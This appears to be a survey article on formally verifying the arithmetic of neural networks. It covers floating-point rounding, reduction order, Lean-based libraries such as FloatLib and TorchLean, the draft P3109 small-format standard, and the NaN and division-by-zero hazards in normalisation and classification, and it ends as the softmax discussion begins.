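# Formal verification of arithmetic in machine-learning systems: what can be proved about a neural network's numbers

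## Numbers, rounding and proof: the background

The formal verification of arithmetic in machine learning is the attempt to prove mathematically how the numbers inside a running neural network can and cannot behave. It is part of formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a program has some property on every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. Mathematicians describe a neural network as a function on the real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but a computer runs it on numbers of 32, 16 or fewer bits. With these numbers, results are rounded and can overflow, and a sum can depend on the order of the additions. A proof about the real-number function may therefore not hold for the program.

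### What a network computes

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with one of the smallest possible networks. One node multiplies its input x by 2 and adds 1. The next node outputs that value if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes the function f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). Training sets the constants, here 2 and 1. The function max(0, ·) is an activation function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

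Large networks contain many more of the same components, with the nodes arranged in layers. Each node takes the outputs x₁, …, xₙ of the previous layer, computes a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and applies an activation function to the result. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

Most of the numerical trouble comes from the weighted sum. ReLU never rounds, because it returns either its input or zero. A weighted sum over thousands of inputs takes thousands of multiplications and additions, and almost any of them may round. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, lists three operations in a large language model that contain long sums: matrix multiplication, which is many weighted sums at once; attention, which mixes information between positions in a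 text; and a normalisation step that rescales a vector by its average size. Albarghouthi treats a network as a graph whose nodes are functions on real numbers. The graph specifies which values each node needs, but not the order in which a node adds up its products. Over the real numbers that order does not matter, because every order gives the same total.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is a number written in base-2 scientific notation with a limited number of digits. It has a sign, a significand (the digits) and an exponent (which places the point). The survey *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) defines the numbers of precision p as those of the form M × 2^(e−p+1), where M is an integer of at most p bits, positive or negative, and the exponent e lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. Its toy system has p = 3 and exponents from −2 to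 2. Between 1 and 2 it contains 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. Between 2 and 4 it contains 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and from 4 upwards it contains only 4, 5, 6 and 7. The spacing doubles at every power of two, so large numbers are further apart than small ones.

The common 32-bit format, float32, stores a number as one sign bit, an eight-bit exponent field E and a 23-bit fraction field F. *A Novel Approach to Generate Correctly Rounded Math Libraries* (2020) gives the decoding rule, which for ordinary float32 values is (1 + F/2^23) × 2^(E−127). For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2^2, so E is 129 and F is 0.625 × 2^23. The format does not store the leading 1, so the 23 fraction bits give 24 bits of precision. An exponent field of all zeros or all ones marks the special cases described below.

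The exact sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls between two floating-point numbers, and the machine has to pick one. IEEE 754, the standard that has governed floating-point arithmetic since 1985, requires correct rounding for the basic operations, which means the machine must return the exact result, rounded once. Under the default rule, round-to-nearest-even, the machine picks the nearest representable number, and if the exact result lies precisely halfway, it picks the neighbour whose integer M is even. In the toy system, 4.5 rounds to 4 and 5.5 rounds to 6. Boldo and colleagues point out that this tie rule is unbiased, which can matter in long sums. The standard also includes the fused multiply-add, which computes xy + z with a single rounding at the end.

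Correct rounding gives a clean error bound. Suppose the exact result t lies between 2^e and 2^(e+1). The floating-point numbers there are 2^(e−p+1) apart, so the nearest one is at most half that distance, 2^(e−p), from t. Dividing by t, which is at least 2^e, leaves a relative error of at most 2^−p. This quantity is the unit roundoff, u. For an addition the bound reads

fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ u,

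where fl(·) stands for the computed value, and the same holds for subtraction, multiplication and division. Most rounding-error analysis rests on this one line, which numerical analysts call the standard model.

The usual bound on relative rounding error holds only in the normal range. Close to zero, the exponent cannot go any lower, and IEEE 754 fills the gap with evenly spaced subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant digits as they shrink. A rounded result there can have a large relative error, though its absolute error stays below a fixed tiny amount. Some hardware replaces subnormals with zero. A result too large for the format becomes an infinity. Operations with no sensible answer, such as ∞ − ∞, 0 × ∞ or 0/0, return NaN ("not a number"), and arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. Infinities and NaNs are called exceptional values. There are also two zeros, +0 and −0, which compare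 as equal. But 1/(+0) is +∞ and 1/(−0) is −∞, so a program can return very different outputs for inputs that compare as equal.

Three formats come up constantly in machine learning. The precisions and ranges here follow Boldo and colleagues.

| Format | Precision p (bits) | Exponent bits | Largest finite value | Unit roundoff u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 8 | about 3.40 × 10^38 | 2^−24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^−8 |
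| float16 | 11 | 5 | 65,504 | 2^−11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^−4 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 8 | about 3.39 × 10^38 | 2^−8 ≈ 3.9 × 10^−3 |

The two 16-bit formats have different weaknesses. Float16 has a narrow range, so 256 × 256 = 65,536 overflows to infinity. Bfloat16 has the same exponent field as float32, and so nearly the same range, but its precision is too low to represent the integer 257. Google's experiments motivated bfloat16 by suggesting that a narrow range harms training more than low precision does. The format is not part of IEEE 754, and implementations have some freedom. *Avoiding breakdown in incomplete factorizations in low precision arithmetic* (2024) notes that Intel's specification, for example, omits subnormals.

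### Fixed-point numbers and integers

Fixed-point formats keep the spacing between values constant. The machine stores an integer k, which represents the value k × s for a scale s chosen by the programmer. With 8-bit signed integers and s = 1/64, the available values run from −2 to just under 2 in steps of 1/64. A quantised network stores its weights and activations this way, as small integers with scale factors. Adding two integers that share a scale is exact as long as the total fits, so within that limit the order of a sum makes no difference. Rounding still happens when the program rescales a total for the next layer, and overflow becomes the main danger because an integer format has no infinity to signal it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), which is mostly about the hazards of floating point, mentions fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because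 its rounding error can be bounded.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Floating-point addition is not associative: (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ. The standard example in float32 uses 2^24, which is 16,777,216. From there upwards the spacing is 2, so 2^24 + 1 lies exactly halfway between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the tie rule sends it down to 2^24. Hence

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

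Every operation here stayed within its error bound. The first addition had a relative error of less than 2^−24, and the subtraction after it was exact. But the subtraction cancelled everything except the part that rounding had already lost, so a negligible error in the intermediate value became a total error in the answer. A bound on single operations therefore does not by itself give a useful bound on a whole sum.

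Adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can change the total. Thinking Machines took 10^−10, 10^−5, 10^−2 and 1 with their negatives, shuffled the eight values 10,000 times, and added them from left to right in double precision (64 bits). The true sum is zero, but the experiment gave 102 different answers, all within about 10^−16 of zero. Rounding error can be negligible or make up the whole result, depending on how far the terms cancel.

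A programmer who calls a library's matrix multiplication normally does not choose the reduction order, meaning the order and grouping in which the machine adds up a sum. Fast libraries split a long sum into blocks, add up the blocks in parallel and combine the partial totals. According to Boldo and colleagues, the split may depend on the number of free cores, the size of the cache and the width of the vector unit. The reduction order therefore often depends on the hardware and what else it is running.

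### What formal verification is, and its tools

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program for the factorial function always stops and returns the factorial of its input. He proved a lemma about each instruction and combined the lemmas into a proof of the whole program. Albarghouthi, who recounts this proof, writes that proofs of programs still follow this pattern. He explains that neural networks do not fit it completely, because Turing could compare his program with a mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody can write down a definition of "a picture of a cat". Verifiers therefore prove narrower statements, each with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. The most studied is robustness, which means that every input within a stated distance of a given input receives the same class. For example, the network still answers "dog" if no pixel differs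 by more than 0.1 from a given picture of a dog.

Correct arithmetic is a little easier to specify than correct recognition of cats, because the formula that the network is supposed to evaluate is known exactly. A claim such as "the program returns the value of this formula to within 0.001" is therefore precise enough to prove in Turing's sense. The method of proof depends on the tool.

Interactive theorem provers, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, give the user a formal language for definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small program that checks each step. The user has to supply the argument, or at least guide the search for it, but the theorem can be very general. For example, *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) uses Lean to prove that rounding to nearest moves any real number by at most half the local spacing, in every binary format that meets its conditions.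 Its mathematics follows Flocq, an older library for Coq. *FloatLib* also includes refinement proofs, which show that a fast implementation returns exactly what its specification prescribes. Proofs in interactive provers take a lot of work and rarely cover a whole trained network with all its weights.

Automatic solvers need far less guidance. The user writes down the network, the precondition and the *negation* of the postcondition as one set of constraints, and the solver searches for numbers that satisfy them all. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. To prove that y = max(0, 2x + 1) never exceeds 3 for x between −1 and 1, for example, the constraints are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, v = 2x + 1, y > 3, and either (v ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (v > 0 and y = v). SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers handle the either-or as logic, while mixed-integer programming turns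 it into a variable that is 0 or 1. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, and the general problem is NP-complete, so the plain method cannot handle large networks.

Bound propagation gives up some precision for speed. The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. For f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) and x in [−1, 1], doubling gives [−2, 2], adding 1 gives [−1, 3], and ReLU gives [0, 3]. These three steps prove the same upper bound of 3 without any search.

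However, interval arithmetic can give loose bounds when several terms depend on the same input. An example is the slightly larger network g(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) − 2·max(0, x), with x in [0, 1]. Its true output is always 1. Interval arithmetic finds [1, 3] for the first term and [0, 2] for the second, then subtracts them as if they were independent, which gives [−1, 3]. This bound is too loose to prove even that the output is positive. Splitting the input range tightens the bound to [0, 2] on each half of [0, 1] and to [0.5, 1.5] on each quarter, which proves that the output is positive. Branch-and-bound verifiers automate this splitting, and more refined propagation methods track how the terms depend on the input.

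A computer must also round the endpoints of its intervals. To keep the exact real-number result inside the interval, a tool should round lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up. For (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 in float32, the addition gives [2^24, 2^24 + 2] and the subtraction then gives [0, 2], which contains the true answer, 1. Enclosing the real-number result does not by itself guarantee that the interval also encloses what a deployed program returns.

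### Three objects a theorem can be about

Given the input x = 2^24, a one-node network that computes max(0, x + 1 − 2^24) returns 1 if it is treated as a function on the real numbers. As a float32 program that adds from left to right, it returns 0. On an actual machine, it returns 0 or 1, depending on whether a compiler or library has rearranged the sum. The function, the program and the machine's execution are different objects, so a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the others.

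The *real-arithmetic network* is the mathematical function on exact real numbers. The *specified network* is a finite-precision program with fixed number formats, rounding rule and order of operations. The *deployed network* is what runs on given hardware with given libraries, compiler and load. Szász and colleagues work with the real-arithmetic and deployed networks, and find that existing robustness verifiers are designed to check the real-arithmetic one. In their definition, a deployed network whose reduction order varies has a set of possible outputs for a single input, and a property must hold for all of them.

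The specified network connects the other two, because it is exact enough for a proof and close enough to the machine for the proof to be useful. In practice, it can be hard to tell how close it is. According to *Balancing Inexactness in Mixed Precision Matrix Computations* (2026), NVIDIA's H100, a widely used graphics processor, supports many number formats, not all of them from IEEE 754. Boldo and colleagues complain that the makers of machine-learning hardware often do not document its arithmetic clearly, so researchers have to infer its behaviour from specially designed tests.

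Three properties recur in the theorems. Totality means that a function returns a value of its declared type on every input, without crashing or running forever. Determinism means that the same declared inputs always give the same bits, which has no definite meaning until someone states what counts as an input. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true under the model of arithmetic it assumes.

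The proofs depend on one another, which sets the order of the work. The first step is to specify the arithmetic, because nothing about rounding can be proved until that is done. The second is to prove that every input yields a usable number, because an error bound is meaningless if the output is NaN. The third is to bound the rounding error, which measures the distance between the specified network and the real-arithmetic one. That bound helps show where robustness proofs over the real numbers fail for deployed networks, and what it takes to prove robustness for the floating-point network itself. Integer networks need separate treatment because they have less rounding to bound and more overflow to rule out. Determinism comes next, as it concerns whether runs agree more than whether they are accurate. The compiler, the chip and the proof checker follow, since each can undo a correct proof.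 The last question is how much a theorem about numbers can establish about a system's behaviour.

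## Specifying the arithmetic a proof is about

A specification of a network's arithmetic has to settle every choice that can change a result, and even one sum involves many such choices. Suppose a program adds up the number 256 followed by 256 ones, keeping its running total in bfloat16. The true total is 512, which bfloat16 can represent, but the program returns 256. Representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the tie rule rounds it back to 256 every time a one is added.

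If the program adds the ones first, it returns 512, because bfloat16 can represent every integer up to 256. It also returns 512 if the accumulator, the register that holds the running total, is a float32. If the machine rounds upwards instead of to nearest, it returns 1,024, because each 1 adds 2 to the total until the total reaches 512, and 4 after that. The sum depends on the number format, the rounding rule, the accumulator width and the order of the additions. A full specification also states whether the machine fuses multiplications with additions, and what it returns when no finite result fits.

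TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics*, a chapter in the documentation of a framework for running and verifying neural networks in Lean, rejects "the model runs in Float32" as a formal statement. A usable claim must specify the kind of number, the order of operations, the conditions under which results stay finite, and the theorem or assumption that connects the executed value to the value in the proof.

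### Three models of an addition

The simplest model ignores rounding and treats every number as an exact real. In this model, a + b is the real sum, the laws of algebra hold, and the usual solvers and bound-propagation methods apply directly. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives for training, returns the true derivative of a network, provided the derivative rule for each operation is correct. The theorem applies to the network over the reals, so it does not rule out an overflow in the program.

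The standard model keeps the reals but allows each operation a relative error ε of magnitude at most u. Because ε can be any value within that bound, one proof covers every machine that is at least this accurate, whatever its tie rule. The model is therefore the natural choice for bounding error over a long computation. But it is too loose to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, since it also allows the result to be 2(1 + ε). It has no infinities, NaNs or signed zeros, so the user has to show separately that every result stays in range.

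Bit-exact semantics specifies the exact output bits of each operation for every pair of input bit patterns. With it, one can prove that two programs return identical bits, or that a certain input produces a NaN. The proofs have more cases, because finite numbers, infinities and NaNs each need their own treatment. Execution is also slow. George, Cruden and colleagues timed one stage of a search for inputs on which a neural controller fails, using ten candidates and a single search step. PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary float32, while TorchLean's bit-level model of float32 took about 1,212 seconds, some 80,000 times as long. Part of that gap presumably arises because PyTorch is an optimised library and TorchLean's model is written in Lean, but the experiment does not separate this effect from the time added by bit-level modelling.

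### Flocq's theory of rounding

Proofs about bits are easier if most of the argument can take place on the real line. Flocq, the Coq library by Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond, makes this possible with a very general definition of a number format. It needs only a base β, which is 2 for binary formats, and a function φ from integers to integers. For a nonzero x, let e be the integer with β^(e−1) ≤ |x| < β^e. The local spacing is then β^φ(e), and x is representable if it is a whole multiple of that spacing. Different choices of φ give different families of formats:

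- φ(e) = e_min gives fixed-point numbers, with the same spacing everywhere.
- φ(e) = e − p gives floating-point numbers of precision p with no limits on the exponent.
- φ(e) = max(e − p, e_min) adds the subnormal numbers near zero.

Rounding x means dividing it by the local spacing, rounding the quotient to an integer, and multiplying that integer by the spacing. In the toy system with p = 3, the number 2.3 lies between 2 and 4, so e = 2 and the spacing is 2^−1. The quotient is 4.6, the nearest integer is 5, and the rounded value is 2.5. Every question about rounding thus becomes a question about integers, and one proof can cover all the formats that fit the definition. However, the definition has no largest number, so any real number can be rounded, including those far too large for the machine to store.

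### FloatLib: a specification and fast versions of it

FloatLib (September 2026) brings this theory to Lean and connects it to stored bits. A user describes a binary format by the widths of its exponent and fraction fields, the offset used to store exponents, and a policy for exceptional values. For addition, multiplication and fused multiply-add, the specification handles exceptional inputs first. It then computes the finite result exactly, as an integer times a power of two, rounds it once and packs the bits.

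George and colleagues show why it matters where a program rounds, using a custom 24-bit format with 8 exponent bits, 15 fraction bits and therefore 16 bits of precision. Let a = 1 + 2^−9, x = 1 − 2^−9 and b = −1, and suppose two programs compute ax + b. The exact product ax is 1 − 2^−18. The first program uses a fused multiply-add, which keeps this product exact, adds −1, and returns the correct answer, −2^−18. The second uses separate operations, so it has to round the product before adding −1. The spacing just below 1 is 2^−16, so the product rounds to 1 and the program returns 0. In float32, both programs would return −2^−18, because 1 − 2^−18 is representable there.

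A specification that computes exactly can be very slow. Adding 2^100 and 1 exactly means building a 101-bit integer and then discarding most of its bits. FloatLib therefore contains faster implementations, each with a refinement proof that covers every input, including exceptional values. For 8-bit formats, a table lists the answers for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. For larger formats, the fast versions discard low bits early, and the proof has to show that this never changes the rounded result.

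Rounding a binary integer to a shorter one depends only on the bits kept, the first bit dropped, and whether any later bit is 1. A fast version can therefore delete a long tail early if it sets the lowest remaining bit to 1 whenever the tail contained a 1. This is safe only if that marker bit stays below the first bit that the final rounding drops. For example, 5 (101 in binary) divided by 4 should round to 1. Deleting one bit early and marking the loss gives 11, or 3, which must then be divided by 2. The marker is now the first bit dropped, so the result is a tie, 3/2, which rounds to the even number 2. FloatLib's theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two positions between the early cut and the final one.

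George and colleagues found a related bug in SoftPosit, a library for posits, which are an alternative to standard floating-point formats. For one set of 14-bit inputs, the exact result of a fused multiply-add is 64,768 + 2^−48, just above the midpoint between two representable numbers. SoftPosit recorded that it had discarded nonzero bits, but then overwrote that record, treated the result as a tie and rounded down instead of up.

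Equality with the specification does not yet say anything about real numbers. For that, FloatLib proves a bridge theorem. Let val(x) be the real number that a bit pattern x represents, R the rounding function on the reals, and ⊕ the specified addition. If x, y and x ⊕ y are all finite, then

val(x ⊕ y) = R(val(x) + val(y)).

The theorem requires a finite result because R has no upper limit, while the format does. In float16, adding the largest finite value, 65,504, to itself gives 131,008. R leaves this sum unchanged because the sum has only 11 significant bits. But the specified addition overflows to infinity, and FloatLib defines val as 0 for infinities and NaNs so that val returns a real number on every input. Without the finiteness condition, the theorem would imply that 0 = 131,008. Anyone who uses the theorem must first prove that the result is finite, usually from bounds on the inputs.

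Sometimes a proof does not need a separate assumption that a result is finite. Sterbenz's lemma says that subtracting two positive floating-point numbers is exact if neither is more than twice the other. The difference cannot exceed the larger input, so it cannot overflow. But the lemma requires subnormal numbers. In float16, where the smallest normal number is 2^−14, subtracting 2^−14 from 1.5 × 2^−14 gives the subnormal 2^−15. Hardware that replaces subnormals with zero returns 0 instead, so the lemma does not hold on that hardware.

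A refinement proof shows that an implementation matches its specification, but no proof in Lean can show that the specification matches the text of IEEE 754. George and colleagues checked their specification against Berkeley TestFloat, a standard test suite, and found no differences in 102,454,320 cases, about 96% of which were fused multiply-adds. The comparison covered result bits and five status flags, but grouped NaNs by class. The tests ran on the logical specification and not on every fast version, which is reasonable because the refinement proofs connect the two. Float32 addition alone has 2^64 possible input pairs, so the tests are strong evidence but not a proof. FloatLib's speed also limits its use. One float32 addition takes about 139 nanoseconds, compared with 23 for SoftFloat, an unverified software library, and both are far slower than hardware.

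### Lean's own floating-point numbers

Until August 2026, Lean users could compute with floating-point numbers but prove almost nothing about them. The built-in types were opaque, so the kernel, the small program that checks proofs, had no definition to work with. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the 32-bit and 64-bit types now wrap a logical model, which the developers validated against native arithmetic on TestFloat cases. Compiled programs still use the processor's own instructions.

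The kernel can now evaluate 0.1 + 0.2 in 64-bit arithmetic and confirm that the result differs from 0.3. It can also distinguish two notions of equality that programmers often confuse. Under the IEEE 754 comparison, a NaN is not equal to itself, and 0.0 equals −0.0. In Lean's logic, where equal things must be interchangeable, a NaN is equal to itself and the two zeros are different. Replacing one notion with the other in a proof could lead to the false conclusion that 1/0.0 and 1/(−0.0) are equal.

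According to The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers*, Lean's floating-point model covers only operations that all supported platforms implement identically. It includes addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, but trigonometric functions, exponentials, logarithms, powers and rounding to an integer remain opaque. The kernel can therefore check the matrix products in a language model's attention layer, but not the attention weights, because softmax computes those from scores by taking exponentials. A user can still prove that the sine of 0.0 is 0.0 by running native code, but Lean then lists the result as an extra axiom.

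The model also contains only one NaN. IEEE 754 allows many bit patterns for NaN, and platforms differ in which one they return, so Lean substitutes a single standard pattern whenever a program reads a NaN's bits. A theorem in Lean therefore cannot describe the NaN bits that a particular chip produces. Confidence that the model matches the machine depends on tests and on the assumption that no foreign code changes settings such as the rounding mode.

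The developers advise against building a large library on the model. They recommend proving that a separate library agrees with it and then transferring the theorems. FloatLib takes this approach for operations including square root and the addition and subtraction of finite inputs. For example, if x, y, z and x + y are finite, its theorems can be used to translate the sum (x + y) + z from Lean's native type to FloatLib's, keeping both rounding steps.

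### A draft standard for small formats

IEEE 754 does not cover the 8-bit and 4-bit formats that chip makers now use for machine learning. An IEEE working group, P3109, is drafting a standard for them. The current draft is version 4.0, from June 2026, of IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2023). IEEE has not approved the draft and forbids using it to claim conformance.

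Four parameters define a P3109 format: the total number of bits, the precision, whether it includes negative numbers, and whether it includes infinities. Every format has exactly one zero and one NaN, which leaves more bit patterns for ordinary numbers. Division by zero gives NaN instead of an infinity, so theorems about IEEE 754 division do not apply unchanged.

Each operation is defined on the reals, extended with infinities and NaN, and its result is then converted to the format according to a rounding mode and a saturation mode. The saturation mode determines what happens above the largest finite value. In the signed 4-bit format with precision 2 and no infinities, the positive values are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so 2 + 2 = 3. The version with infinities replaces 3 with infinity, so 2 + 2 is either 2 or infinity, depending on the saturation mode.

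The draft takes the unusual approach of defining the dot product of two blocks of numbers as the exact sum of the exact products, rounded once at the end. An exact sum does not depend on order, so the draft does not need to specify a reduction order. Hardware that rounds along the way must still return the same results. Otherwise it must be declared approximate, with a different name for the operation and a stated limit on how many representable values its answer can be from the defined one. The same rule applies to hardware that flushes subnormals to zero. The definition applies only within a block, so a program that adds up the results of many blocks still has to choose an order.

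In *FLoPS*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) formalised the draft in Lean. They represent a finite number as a pair of integers, a significand and an exponent, and prove that these pairs correspond one-to-one both to the bit patterns and to the real values in the draft. A theorem about the pairs therefore also holds for the bits. In the process they found several errors in the draft, which the working group has since fixed.

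Their results show that known properties of floating-point algorithms need new proofs at very low precision. FastTwoSum recovers the rounding error of an addition by computing s = a + b, then z = s − a, then t = b − z. Chang and colleagues prove that when saturation changes the sum, t is exactly the amount lost, in every rounding mode. In the 4-bit example above, a = b = 2 gives s = 3, z = 1 and t = 1, and s + t is the true sum, 4. By contrast, known properties of ExtractScalar, which splits a number into a leading and a trailing part, fail in formats with one bit of precision. All significands in these formats equal 1, so "round to even" cannot use them to break ties, and the draft uses the exponent instead. In the signed 4-bit version, 1.5 rounds down to 1 but 3 rounds up to 4.

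FloatLib also implements P3109, working from a later draft than FLoPS. George and colleagues compared the two libraries on 529,152 results in three shared formats, and every bit agreed. This is useful evidence that both groups read the draft the same way, though the comparison would not reveal a mistake in the draft itself.

### From single operations to a whole network

A network is a large number of such operations connected in a graph. TorchLean gives that graph a precise meaning. Each node is labeled with its operation, such as "linear" or "ReLU". Each tensor, or array of numbers, has its shape as part of its type, so Lean rejects a network that multiplies matrices of incompatible shapes before anyone runs it. The graph has no cycles, and each value is defined exactly once. The program evaluates the nodes in topological order, with each node after the nodes it depends on.

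The same graph can be evaluated with different kinds of numbers, as the table shows for the earlier network max(0, x + 1 − 2^24) at x = 2^24.

| Node | Exact reals | float32 | Intervals with float32 endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = x + 1 | 2^24 + 1 | 2^24 | [2^24, 2^24 + 2] |
| v₂ = v₁ − 2^24 | 1 | 0 | [0, 2] |
| v₃ = max(0, v₂) | 1 | 0 | [0, 2] |

George and colleagues describe the meaning of a TorchLean graph as total and deterministic, and both properties follow from how the graph is built. The graph is finite and has no cycles, and each operation is a mathematical function that returns a tensor of the right shape for every input, so evaluation visits each node once and always produces a value. That value is deterministic because each function has only one result for given inputs, and the order in which independent nodes are evaluated does not affect it. NaN counts as a value here,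 so totality does not guarantee a usable output.

TorchLean states its theorems about float32 sums for a specified tree of additions, not for every possible order, because the order of the nodes does not determine the order of the additions inside a node. It has two models of float32. One rounds real numbers, which suits error bounds, and the other computes on bits. A bridge theorem shows that the two models agree as long as the results are finite.

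TorchLean can also run networks on graphics processors, but it does not verify the programs that do so, which are called kernels (unrelated to Lean's proof-checking kernel). It explicitly marks them as outside the verified code and specifies what each should compute and under which conditions, including the data layout, rounding mode and reduction order. Where only tests support a kernel's agreement with its specification, TorchLean records that agreement as an assumption. NVIDIA's matrix libraries, the compiler and the driver are also outside the verified code, as are external libraries for functions such as the exponential.

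Naming these assumptions makes it possible to check them one at a time. But nearly all the arithmetic in a large model takes place in such kernels, so a theorem about the deployed network depends on the assumptions for almost every operation. The assumptions are also hard to check where the hardware's arithmetic is undocumented.

### What an exchange file leaves open

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a common format for moving networks between programs, rather than from a Lean definition. At VNN-COMP, the competition for neural-network verifiers, each problem consists of an ONNX network and a property to prove. The ONNX file does not determine the arithmetic, so it is not a complete specification.

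Some of the uncertainty arises during export. One way to export a network is to run it once and record the operations, but George and colleagues point out that this can miss branches the run did not take. ONNX also revises its set of operators over time, so each file has to specify which version it uses. A verifier that interprets an operator differently from the program that wrote the file will analyse a different network.

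Even a perfect export leaves the details of each operator's arithmetic to the runtime, the software that executes the graph. A matrix-multiplication node specifies which matrices to multiply, but the runtime determines how to group the sums, how wide the accumulator is and whether to fuse operations. If the graph sums the number 256 and 256 ones in bfloat16, one runtime can return 256 and another 512, and both will have executed the graph as written. To prove anything about either result, a verifier needs the missing details from another source, such as the runtime's documentation or source code.

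## Proving that every input yields a usable number

Even a full specification of the arithmetic does not establish that the results are usable. The claim that a network always returns an answer can mean four things: that the network is total as a mathematical function, that the program computing it halts, that the result is finite, or that the result answers the question the network's designers intended.

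In float32, x/x is a total function, meaning it returns a result for every input, but at x = 0 that result is NaN. Finite results can be wrong too. *DeepStability* (Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le, 2022), a study of numerical problems in the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries, describes an implementation of cosine similarity that returned 1.0000002, although the cosine of an angle never exceeds 1.

### How proof assistants enforce totality

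Lean and Rocq normally accept a recursive definition only if its recursion provably ends. Otherwise, a user could define f(n) = f(n) + 1, subtract f(n) from both sides to prove 0 = 1, and from that prove any statement.

The easiest case is structural recursion, in which each recursive call works on a smaller piece of the argument. The sum of a list, for example, is 0 if the list is empty, and otherwise the first element plus the sum of the rest. The rest is always shorter, so the recursion eventually stops. Both systems automatically check that the argument shrinks and that the definition covers every case.

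For other recursions, the user proves termination by choosing a quantity that cannot decrease forever, such as a natural number, and showing that every recursive call lowers it. For example, a function that counts how many times n can be halved calls itself on n/2, rounded down. The user proves that this value is smaller than n whenever n is positive.

Lean also lets programmers skip the check by marking a function as "partial". Lean then requires only that the return type contain at least one value, and its logic treats the function as an unspecified function of that type. The function is total in the logic even though the compiled program may run forever. Users can prove almost nothing about the function's output.

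### Conventions for dividing by zero

A total division function must return a value for 1/0. Lean's mathematical library defines division on all pairs of real numbers and sets x/0 = 0. Floating-point types are an exception and keep the IEEE 754 results, according to the documentation in LeanSearch's *Init.Data.Float32*.

The convention does not make the logic inconsistent, because theorems that hold only for a nonzero divisor include that condition, as (a/b) × b = a does with b ≠ 0. Other theorems hold without the condition, which saves work. Kevin Buzzard's standard example, in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), is (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, where both sides are 0 if c is 0. A contributor to the Rocq forum thread *Division and Mod by 0* argues that such proofs are no weaker than ordinary ones, since they also cover the case of a zero divisor.

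The alternative is to require a proof at each division that the divisor is not zero. *Adventures in Formalization 4* (Mulligan, 2015) explains that the proof assistant Agda does this but tries to find the proof automatically. In a library without that automation, even 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) needs three such proofs, an example that a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) uses to show how awkward the approach becomes.

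Wayne's *divide by zero* defends the convention as valid mathematics but warns that a convention that suits a theorem prover may not suit a programming language. This difference affects neural networks because they compute in floating point, where Buzzard's identity fails for a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The left side is 1/0 = ∞, while the right side is 0/0 + 1/0 = NaN.

### Normalising a constant vector

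A normalisation layer subtracts a vector's mean from each entry and divides by the standard deviation. If the vector is (3, 3, 3, 3), both the differences and the standard deviation are 0. Over the reals in Lean, the output is (0, 0, 0, 0) because Lean defines division by zero as 0. One can therefore prove that the layer's outputs sum to zero without assuming that the standard deviation is nonzero. The float32 program computes 0/0 four times and returns four NaNs. The theorem is correct, but it does not rule out this failure in the float32 program.

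The usual remedy is to add a small constant ε to the variance, so that the layer divides by √(variance + ε). With ε = 10^−5, the divisor is about 0.003 and the output is 0. However, ε must be large enough not to round to 0 in the chosen format. In float16, whose smallest positive value is about 6 × 10^−8, an ε of 10^−8 rounds to 0 and the layer outputs NaN again.

Without ε, a constant vector can also produce a finite but meaningless answer. For example, adding ten copies of 0.1 from left to right in double precision gives 1 − 2^−53, and dividing by 10 gives a mean 2^−56 below the stored value of 0.1. Each entry therefore differs from the mean by 2^−56, and the computed standard deviation is also 2^−56. The program returns ten 1s instead of the correct ten 0s, and a check for NaNs would not catch the error.

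### What a NaN does to a classifier

A program can keep running when a network's scores include a NaN. The Lean Language Reference notes that every comparison involving a NaN returns false. Suppose a program finds the highest score by starting with the first one and replacing it whenever a later score is greater. With scores (NaN, 5, 2), neither 5 > NaN nor 2 > NaN is true, so the program picks the first class. With (5, NaN, 7), it skips the NaN and picks the third.

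Suppose the programmer writes the test as "replace unless the new score is at most the current one". For real numbers, this is the same rule. But with scores (5, NaN, 2), the NaN replaces 5, then 2 replaces the NaN, and the program picks the class with the lowest numerical score. In all these cases the program returns a valid class number, and nothing later in the system reveals the problem.

Other operations can hide a NaN by replacing it with 0, which looks like ordinary data. A ReLU that returns x if x > 0 and 0 otherwise does this, as do Lean's conversions from floating point to integers.

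The same problem can arise from how the property is stated. Over the reals, "the dog score is at least as high as every other score" and "no other score is higher than the dog score" are equivalent. If the dog score is NaN, however, the first statement is false and the second is true. A verifier that searches for an input on which another score is higher will not count the NaN as a counterexample, so it may certify a network that has no usable dog score. It is safer to prove separately that every score is finite.

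### Softmax

Softmax converts scores x₁, …, xₙ into probabilities by dividing each exp(xᵢ) by the sum of these exponentials. exp(x) overflows when x exceeds about 88.7 in float32 or about 11.09 in float16.

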